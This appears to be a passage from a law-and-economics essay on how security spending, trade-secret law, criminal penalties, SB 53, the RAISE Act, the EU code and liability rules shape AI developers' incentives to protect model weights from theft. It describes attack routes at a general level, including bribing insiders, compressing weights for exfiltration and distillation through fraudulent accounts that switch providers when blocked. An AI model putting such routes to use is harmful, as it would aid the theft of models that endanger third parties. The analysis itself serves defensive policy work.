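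Cheaper attacks make each of RAND's security levels less reassuring, because each level is defined by the abilities of the attackers it is meant to stop. If a criminal gang can rent skills that only a state used to have, a developer that wants to stop the gang will need some SL4 measures as well as those in SL3.

A car thief may give up if the average car becomes a little less profitable to steal. If someone can attempt to steal model weights for a few thousand dollars and stands to gain hundreds of millions, they will keep trying until the haul or their chance of success has fallen almost to nothing. Protecting weights would then deter few attempts, and most of its benefit would have to come from making attempts fail. This is an inference from the theory of burglary, and nobody has measured how people who steal weights respond to protection.

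If a thief could use a model, without restrictions or monitoring, to attack hospitals' computers or help design a weapon, a precaution that stops him from getting the weights is valuable to society even if it deters nobody. The people he would harm are neither the owner nor the thief, and nothing offsets their loss. Shavell's conclusion that making a theft fail has no social value in itself doesn't hold here, because it treats theft as only a transfer from owner to thief.

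The developer's own loss is closer to a transfer. If a rival uses the copy to undercut the developer, customers pay less and the rival earns more, so part of what the developer loses goes to them. (Developers who expect thieves to take their models will also invest less in training new ones, which is a real cost, but one that they have reason to consider when they decide how much to protect.)

### Two developers

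Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and each faces a 10% chance that someone will steal its weights. A could spend $20 million on security, which would cut its own risk to 4%, but some thieves would turn to B and raise its risk to 14%. Each theft costs the victim $300 million and outsiders $2 billion. These numbers are invented, and the $2 billion could be the average of many thefts that do little harm and a few that do an enormous amount.

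| Expected loss | A doesn't spend | A spends $20m | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $30m | $12m | −$18m |
| Developer B | $30m | $42m | +$12m |
| Outsiders | $400m | $360m | −$40m |
| Total | $460m | $414m | −$46m |

The security would cost A $20 million and save it $18 million, so A doesn't buy it. But society would gain $46 million, or $26 million after the cost of the security. A therefore spends too little on security from society's point of view, even though two thirds of the thefts it would prevent at A would happen to B instead.

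Whether the spending benefits society depends on how much each theft harms outsiders. The spending reduces the expected number of thefts by 0.02, so it breaks even for society if each theft does $1 billion of harm, $300 million to the victim and $700 million to outsiders. If we count the victim's loss as a pure transfer, the harm to outsiders must be the full $1 billion.

The conclusion is the opposite if theft harms no outsiders but costs the victim $400 million. A now saves $24 million by spending $20 million, so it goes ahead. Most of that saving comes at B's expense, as when a household's alarm sign sends the burglar next door. Society gains only $8 million, so the other $12 million A spends is wasted.

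A lawmaker can't tell from the amount alone whether developers spend too much or too little on security. Spending $20 million to protect a model is a bargain for society if the model would be dangerous if stolen, and mostly a waste if it wouldn't be.

Letting the developers decide together wouldn't help. If the effects of their spending add up and both spend $20 million, each faces a risk of 8%. Together they would pay $40 million to save $12 million, so they would agree not to spend the money, even though society would gain $92 million if they did. They want less protection than is best for society because most of the benefit goes to outsiders, whereas victims who act together in Shavell's model want more than is best.

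Security also has a cost that the $20 million leaves out. RAND warns that its higher security levels require sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and a developer that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. A's lost sales are partly B's gain, so security costs A more than it costs society. This gives developers another reason to spend too little on security, at least while they are competing to release the next model.

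### How much theft would move

The rise in B's risk is the least certain part of the example. No study has measured displacement between AI developers, and the nearest evidence is about cars. If 18% of the prevented thefts moved to B, matching the displacement rate in the Mexican LoJack study, B's risk would rise only to about 11.1%, and society would gain $113 million from A's spending. With $2 billion of harm to outsiders, the spending would be worthwhile unless more than about 85% of the prevented thefts moved to B.

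But theft from AI developers may not follow the pattern of Ford thefts in Mexico. Car thieves had thousands of Explorers to choose from and steady demand for parts. Only a handful of companies have leading models, and a thief who has one may not need another. If he failed to steal one company's model and would be equally happy with another's, he would almost certainly try to steal that one, and displacement could be well above 18%.

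A determined state might not behave like that either. If it wants every leading developer's weights, it will attack all of them whatever A does, especially once AI agents let it make extra attempts with little effort. A's security then leaves B's risk at 10%, and society gains $138 million.

Displacement also requires thieves to have some idea of who is well protected. Several developers have published policies that link a model's capabilities to the security it needs, which lets attackers make a rough comparison. But the details of a developer's defences are mostly hidden precautions, which an attacker may discover only by trying. He may then move on to another developer, as a car thief who meets an immobiliser may move on to another car.

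The social value of A's spending depends on who the next victim is. If B's model is less capable, so that its theft would cost outsiders $500 million instead of $2 billion, A's spending is worth $106 million to society even with the original two-thirds displacement. Mikos makes the same argument about burglars who move to people with less to lose. The argument does not apply if B has an equally capable model and worse security, as one would expect of a company rushing to catch up.

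### Copies, employees and chatbots

Besides robbing another developer, a thief may be able to avoid A's defences by stealing a copy of A's model held elsewhere. RAND points out that a less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive security system, and developers may have to put copies in cloud data centres or on customers' premises. Suppose that thieves have a 4% chance of getting the weights from A and an independent 10% chance of getting them from a hosting company. The total risk is 13.6%. If A cuts its own risk from 4% to 1%, the total falls only to 10.9%, and it falls by less if thieves who fail at A then try the host.

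A has a reason to worry about this kind of displacement because it bears the loss wherever the thief finds the copy. The host may lose a customer if someone steals A's weights, but it doesn't lose the $300 million that A does. A can ask for better security in the contract and make the host pay for failures, which should address A's own loss, but nobody negotiates for the outsiders.

Thieves can also target people instead of computers. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate among the ways to get at weights, and calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, a level that isn't designed to stop them. As networks become harder to break into, bribing an employee becomes relatively more attractive, just as stealing car keys from houses did after cars were fitted with immobilisers. Extortion, like burglary for car keys, can hurt someone the thief would have left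 alone if the original method had still worked.

The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose that each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of handing them over. The risk of a theft is then 9.5% a year with 1,000 people and 0.3% with 30. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights couldn't be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them would make such a cut less disruptive.

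If the weights are well protected, a thief may steal the developer's training methods instead. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its training methods are spread across documents, conversations and employees' heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods roughly every eight months halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance, so they are well worth stealing. A thief with the methods still has to pay for training, so they are a poor substitute for weights if he is a criminal but a good one if he runs an AI company.

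The most visible substitute for stealing weights is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. It copies ability without the weights, and the copier needs only an account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the extraction made their development much faster and cheaper.

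Developers have found this copying hard to stop. Just Security reports that Anthropic accused three of the companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also inconvenience many ordinary customers.

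The advisory also describes an unusually easy form of displacement. The companies spread their requests across several providers, and when a developer blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another. A burglar who finds bars on a window has to walk to the next house, but this kind of switch takes almost no effort. A developer that blocks distillers may therefore achieve little unless the cloud companies and resellers that offer its model also block them.

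It is less clear how much distillation happens because weights are hard to steal. A company that could take the weights would have less reason to train on millions of the model's answers. But distillation is cheap, and Just Security argues that those who do it face almost no penalty, so many of them would probably do it regardless of how well developers guarded their weights. Distillers also get less than a full copy, though outsiders can't easily measure how much less, and the resulting model may have weaker safeguards.

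Suppose that in the two-developer example, whenever A's spending prevents a theft rather than moving it to B, the thief distills a model instead and does 40% as much harm. Society's gain falls from $46 million to about $28 million, still more than the $20 million cost. The spending stops being worthwhile if distillation does more than about 57% as much harm as theft. Distillation that was happening anyway shouldn't count against A's security, because A's spending didn't cause it.

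### Marked weights and hidden trackers

Developers could take a cheaper precaution than strengthening their security, similar to installing LoJack in a car. At little cost, they can add a forensic watermark to their weights. This is a hidden pattern that survives copying and shows where a model came from. Thieves can compress weights to get them out of a data centre faster, which weakens defences that rely on the files being enormous, but a watermark doesn't need to prevent copying to be useful. If thieves knew that some models had watermarks but not which, the developers that used them might also protect those that didn't, as LoJack owners protected other car owners in Boston.

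The comparison with LoJack fails once someone identifies the stolen property. The police could return most stolen cars that had LoJack, but nobody can recover weights in that sense, because the owner still has the original and seizing one copy doesn't remove any others. A court might stop a company from using a stolen model, but it can do very little about one that thousands of people have downloaded.

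A LoJack transmitter also lets the police locate the stolen car, while a watermark is useful only if someone can examine the suspected copy. If *d* is the chance that this happens, *r* the chance that punishment follows, and *J* the thief's loss from that punishment, a watermark adds *drJ* to his expected sanction.

A rival company might expect to make $200 million by selling access to a stolen model. The developer can test a model that is on sale, so *d* might be 90%. If *r* is 50% and the company stands to lose $500 million, the watermark adds $225 million to its expected sanction, enough to deter the theft. An intelligence agency that runs the same model in a guarded building might face a *d* of 1% and an *r* of nearly zero, so even a perfect watermark adds almost nothing to its expected sanction. Indictments of people in China will probably be hard to enforce, according to Just Security,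 so a Chinese company might also have little to fear unless it has business elsewhere to lose.

Model theft has no obvious equivalent of the chop shops that LoJack exposed, because a state may steal one model and keep it. Watermarks seem more useful against people within reach of the law. A developer could put a different watermark in each host's copy, so that the mark in a leaked model would identify the host. That would make it easier to hold the host to its contract and to find an employee who sold the copy.

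The criminals who resell stolen access look more like car thieves, because they rob many companies and depend on a market. The closest thing to LoJack against them may be a honeypot, a decoy file or password that alerts the security team when an intruder uses it. RAND includes honeypots in SL3. Because intruders can't tell which passwords are decoys, a gang that uses hundreds of stolen passwords is likely to use a decoy eventually, even if decoys are rare. If an alert led investigators to the gang or its resale service, other companies would benefit too. But that benefit depends on how many of these groups the police can reach. With LoJack, police could drive to the garage, whereas Google's investigators traced these groups to several regions of the world.

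## Legal rules that push AI developers to protect model weights

In the example of two AI developers, A refuses to pay $20 million for security that would save it $18 million, although society would gain $46 million. A legal rule would persuade A to buy the security if it added just over $2 million a year to the cost of going without it.

### Reasonable measures

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The federal definition, 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), covers all kinds of technical information, including codes, so it should cover unreleased weights. It applies in both lawsuits and prosecutions. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, criminal juries consider the owner's measures. If a developer took too little care, it can't sue the thief for taking a trade secret, and prosecutors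 can't convict him of it, though he may still be guilty of hacking. This is a harsher form of contributory fault than a rule that only shortens the thief's sentence.

Posner (1991), in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*, explained how courts should judge the measures. Rockwell made printing presses and gave machine shops detailed drawings to make spare parts. It kept the originals in a vault, but its 200 engineers could make copies, and the shops could keep theirs even if they had bid for the work and lost. When 100 of the drawings turned up at a competitor run by a former employee, Rockwell sued. A district judge threw out the suit, ruling that Rockwell had been too careless, but the appeals court revived it.

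Posner gave several reasons for requiring precautions. If an owner guarded a secret well, the defendant probably got it by improper means, and the secret was probably worth something. An owner who let a secret become public would get a windfall if he could collect damages from someone who happened to steal it. None of these reasons concerns harm to outsiders.

According to Posner, how much care is reasonable depends on its costs and benefits, and the costs include slower work. If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, so "perfect security is not optimum security". But Posner weighed essentially only the owner's costs and benefits. On that test, A acts reasonably when it refuses to spend $20 million to save $18 million, so it keeps its legal protection and has no reason to spend more.

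Courts may require much less than that. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* that the Fourth Circuit let a claim over software code proceed because the owner had made employees sign confidentiality agreements. The court stressed that the precautions required depend on the secret and its context. Meade complains in *Indecision* that courts apply the requirement inconsistently, sometimes within one jurisdiction. This uncertainty may lead cautious owners to spend more than courts would require. Gershenson and Pope (2026) warn in *Trade Secrets 2026* of an arms race in which owners have to keep improving their precautions and end up over-investing.

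An owner that has clearly met the standard, however, gains nothing by exceeding it. Suppose that confidentiality agreements and basic access controls would satisfy a court and cost A $2 million a year. Three in ten of the likely thieves are companies that a court can reach, and A would recover $200 million from any of them. If the risk of theft is 10% a year, the right to sue is worth $6 million a year, so A pays the $2 million.

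The right to sue then makes further security less attractive. A recovers an average of $60 million per theft, which reduces its average loss from $300 million to $240 million. The extra security still costs $20 million but now saves A $14.4 million, down from $18 million. If all the likely thieves work for a foreign state, the right to sue is worth nothing, so the fear of losing it doesn't justify spending even the $2 million.

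The test also gives developers little reason to protect copies of the weights held by other companies. Posner held that Rockwell kept its protection when it gave drawings to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose. A developer presumably also keeps its protection when it gives weights to a cloud company that agrees to keep them secret, even if that company's security is worse. Handing over a secret without such an agreement is riskier. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the first decision to deal directly with someone who put supposed secrets into a chatbot, as a case about losing protection through voluntary disclosure.

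Lemley (2015) argues in *Trade Secrets as IP Rights* that trade-secret law should reduce what owners spend on secrecy. DuPont, for example, didn't have to put a roof over a half-built chemical plant, because a court protected it from a competitor's aerial photographer. Lemley cites Robert Sherwood's finding that companies in Mexico and Brazil, where legal protection was weak, built walls, posted armed guards and hired relatives instead of better-qualified strangers. Owners have to pay to physically protect every secret, but they pay for a lawsuit only after a theft.

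Lemley acknowledges that one fence around many secrets can be cheaper than suing over each. Model weights seem close to this exception, because a few guarded servers can protect a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and no lawsuit can make a leaked file secret again. In addition, the spending Lemley regards as waste protects only the secret's owner, whereas security for a dangerous model also protects other people.

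### Prison for insiders and sanctions for buyers

The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets. The maximum penalty for each count is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, or 15 years and $5 million if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

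The main AI case under the Act concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports prosecutors' evidence that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over a year. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, so the theft involved the technology for making weights rather than the weights themselves. Ding founded a company in China in 2023 while still working at Google.

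In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* announced that he had acted for the benefit of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China or knew that he would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

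On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, but reports differ on the amount. Business Today gives it as $25,000, and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

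Such a sentence would not deter an insider whom a government was willing to pay well. If he would pay $1 million to avoid a year in prison, has a 50% chance of being convicted, and would owe $200,000 in restitution and fines if convicted, his expected sanction is $600,000. Even ten years in prison would raise it to only about $5 million, which is little to a buyer who expects to gain hundreds of millions.

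Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). That argument would be even more troubling in a case about model weights, because a spy who copies a dangerous model may cause its developer no loss while putting many other people at risk. A sentence based on the owner's loss could then be far too light.

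The buyer of stolen secrets is harder to punish. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) describes the prosecution of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company accused of buying DuPont's secret method for making a white pigment. The California engineer who supplied the method, under contracts worth about $28 million, got 15 years in prison. Pangang spent years arguing that it had not been properly served with a summons and that it had immunity. It lost the immunity argument twice, but in July 2026, a week into the trial, the government dropped the case for good without explanation.

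Penalties therefore mostly reach people in the United States. They make it more expensive for a state to recruit an insider but do little to deter that state from hacking the developer from abroad.

The government can sanction a buyer without an arrest or a trial. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, an incubator that had invested in it, and three related Chinese firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It acted under a law against trade-secret theft, as OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows. Just Security had advised against using that law to punish distillation because it is unclear whether a model's answers are trade secrets, though there would be less doubt about stolen weights.

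Sanctions hurt only those with foreign business to lose, which excludes intelligence agencies. Companies can also evade them. Just Security cites a finding that Chinese firms under American export restrictions set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

### When tougher penalties make developers careless

Tougher penalties could also lead developers to protect their weights less. Suppose A faces a 12% risk of theft instead of 10%, and the $20 million of security still removes 60% of it. The security would cut the risk to 4.8% and save A $21.6 million in expected losses, so A buys it. Congress then raises the penalty for theft, and a sixth of would-be thieves give up. A's risk without the security is now 10%, so the security is worth only $18 million to A. A cancels the spending, and its actual risk rises from 4.8% to 10%.

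A real developer would cut back gradually, so the effect would be smaller. Whether the effect is desirable depends on how much each theft costs outsiders. Leaving developer B aside, A saves $20 million on security and loses another $15.6 million to theft, so it gains $4.4 million. Society also gains if each theft costs outsiders less than about $85 million. But if each theft costs them $2 billion, the additional thefts cost them $104 million a year.

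If a stolen model would do little harm, it is good for the threat of prison to replace some spending on security. For dangerous models, tougher penalties work better alongside a rule that stops developers from cutting back on security. Such cutbacks are also less of a concern when a developer mainly fears foreign states, because those states hardly respond to penalties, so tougher ones give the developer no reason to spend less.

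### Three laws on AI security

California, New York and the European Union have written rules for developers of the most capable models. California and New York measure a model's size by the number of calculations used to train it, and impose the duty to protect weights only on developers above a revenue threshold. The EU's main test is also the number of calculations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
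|---|---|---|---|
| What it says about weights | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights | Much the same, after amendments | Decide which thieves the security should stop, then take measures that stop them |
| Whom it binds | Developers with over $500m in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same group | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
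| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Yes; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026 |

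SB 53 doesn't say how secure weights must be, so A could comply by describing the measures it already takes and continuing to follow them, without spending more. The law forbids A from promising more than it delivers, which may matter to customers and investors. But if A promised the $20 million of security and broke its promise, a single $1 million penalty would be less than the $2 million a year that A would lose by keeping it, though penalties for several violations might add up to more.

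The law also does little about thefts that nobody notices. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a government quietly ran a stolen model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground. The EU code asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including those in which weights leave the developer's control, within five days of learning of them. Early reports could help other developers find the same intruder.

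Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. But the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, whether or not their developers signed the code. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The EU's penalty is large enough to matter. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million. If better security lowers the chance of that fine by a third of a percentage point, it is worth another $2 million a year, which is what A needs. But the meaning of "adequate" security is open to argument. The code requires security to address at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, and lets the developer decide which other attackers it should expect, including foreign governments, whose thefts could be the most harmful.

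The code exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes economic sense because stealing such a model gains a thief little and barely reduces outsiders' safety. The rules also cover most leading developers at once, which limits displacement, as compulsory immobilisers did.

### Suing the developer for what the thief does

People harmed by a stolen model will rarely get compensation from the thief, so they may want to sue the developer. Lakdawalla and Talley (2005), in *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, analyse a similar problem. They model a terrorist group that divides its resources between attacking several targets and a peaceful activity. Courts can't hold the terrorists liable, but they can order payments between the targets' owners and people injured in an attack.

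The owner of a building may protect it too little from terrorists because some of the victims would be passers-by. Passers-by make the building a more attractive target by gathering there, and compensation gives them less reason to stay away. Strengthening one building may also lead terrorists to attack another instead.

Ordinary liability, which makes the attacked owner compensate the injured, corrects only the first effect. In Lakdawalla and Talley's best scheme, the attacked owner pays damages for the harm to passers-by, but the money goes to the owners of buildings that weren't attacked. Passers-by therefore bear the losses from the risk they attract, and owners pay for the risk they shift to each other. The damages need not equal anyone's actual loss.

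The third effect matters most for AI developers. If A were liable for the full $2 billion that a theft costs outsiders, each theft would cost A $2.3 billion. Security that cut A's risk by six percentage points would then be worth $138 million to A but only $46 million to society, because two thirds of the thefts that A avoids would happen to B instead. A would be willing to pay $100 million for that security, which would leave society $54 million worse off.

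A second payment, from A to B, would correct this. A's security raises B's risk by four percentage points, which costs B $92 million if B is also liable to outsiders. If A had to compensate B for this, the security would be worth $46 million to A, the same as its worth to society. A court could instead give A the same incentive by awarding outsiders only about $467 million per theft. Either way, the court would have to know how many thefts A's security diverts, which nobody has measured.

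Compensation could also make outsiders careless. A hospital that expected full compensation for a cyberattack would have less reason to protect its own computers, even though hospitals don't attract model thieves in the way that crowds attract terrorists. This is a reason to make the developer pay in full but give the hospital less, which Lakdawalla and Talley's separation of the two payments would allow.

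Existing law fits these payments badly. Lakdawalla and Talley think people injured in an attack have a plausible claim against the target, but must show that the target owed them a duty and that the attacker's crime didn't break the chain of causation. Courts have disagreed about this in cases where a thief crashed a car whose owner had left the keys inside. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal judge allowed claims against airlines, aircraft makers and the World Trade Center to proceed. Someone harmed by a stolen AI model would also have to prove which model the attacker used, which could be very hard if similar ones were free to download.

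The closest precedent Lakdawalla and Talley find for a claim by B against A is the law on floodwater. A landowner who builds a dyke can cause flooding on neighboring land. In just over 20 American states the neighbors have no claim, in about as many the landowner is strictly liable, and in just under ten liability depends on whether the dyke was reasonable. Courts seem very unlikely to apply these rules to a company's passwords.

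Lakdawalla and Talley therefore prefer a public insurance pool that potential targets would have to join, with direct compensation for victims. For AI, a pool that covered every leading developer and paid outsiders' losses would have good reason to encourage the right amount of security. It would save $46 million if A bought the $20 million of protection, so it could offer A a discount of up to $46 million. An ordinary cyber insurer that covered only A would ignore the extra thefts from B. But the pool would have to judge each developer's risk, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how well the best defences work.

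### Paying for defence

A government could pay part of the cost. A and B each need a little over $2 million to go ahead. If both accept, together they spend $40 million on security and society gets $92 million in benefits, so a total subsidy of just over $4 million produces a net gain of $52 million.

That is a much smaller share of the price than the 95% subsidy that seemed justified for LoJack, because A and B already willingly pay most of the security's cost. But they may claim to need a larger subsidy than they do. Officials can't easily tell which security a developer would have bought anyway, and voters may object to paying rich companies to protect their own property.

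Help in kind, such as shared intelligence, avoids some of these problems. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no developer can buy. Just Security notes that OpenAI has suggested more intelligence sharing, but argues that such measures only defend against copying and don't deter it. That objection is weaker when the thief is a state that nobody can deter.

### The case against pressing harder

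Strict security duties burden small firms most. A $20 million cost is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million. California and New York avoid this by exempting companies with $500 million or less in revenue from the duty to secure weights. But a small company can own a dangerous model, and thieves who can't get past larger developers' security may target it instead. If theft from a small company would do as much harm as theft from a large one, subsidizing the small company seems better than exempting it.

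Security also slows research, as in Posner's example of the engineers with a single drawing. Suppose new controls take up 3% of the working time of each of A's 1,000 researchers, and a researcher's time is worth $1 million a year, including the computing power the researcher directs. That adds $30 million to the $20 million bill, for a total of $50 million. This exceeds society's $46 million gain, so a rule that forced A to adopt the controls would do more harm than good.

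A duty to publish security practices may help thieves choose a target, because it makes hidden precautions observable. SB 53 lets developers black out details to protect cybersecurity, though even a vague description can reveal which developers have weaker security. Under the EU code, the full documents go to the Commission's AI Office and the public gets at most a summary. The EU approach seems better, although a file describing every developer's defences would itself be a valuable target for thieves.

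A fixed list of required devices would probably go out of date even sooner than the immobiliser rules, because attacks on computer networks are improving faster than car theft methods did. The EU code reduces this risk by specifying which attackers security should stop, and California makes developers review their frameworks every year. That flexibility will make violations harder for a regulator to prove, because checking whether a developer encrypts its weights is much easier than checking whether it could keep out a gang using next year's AI.
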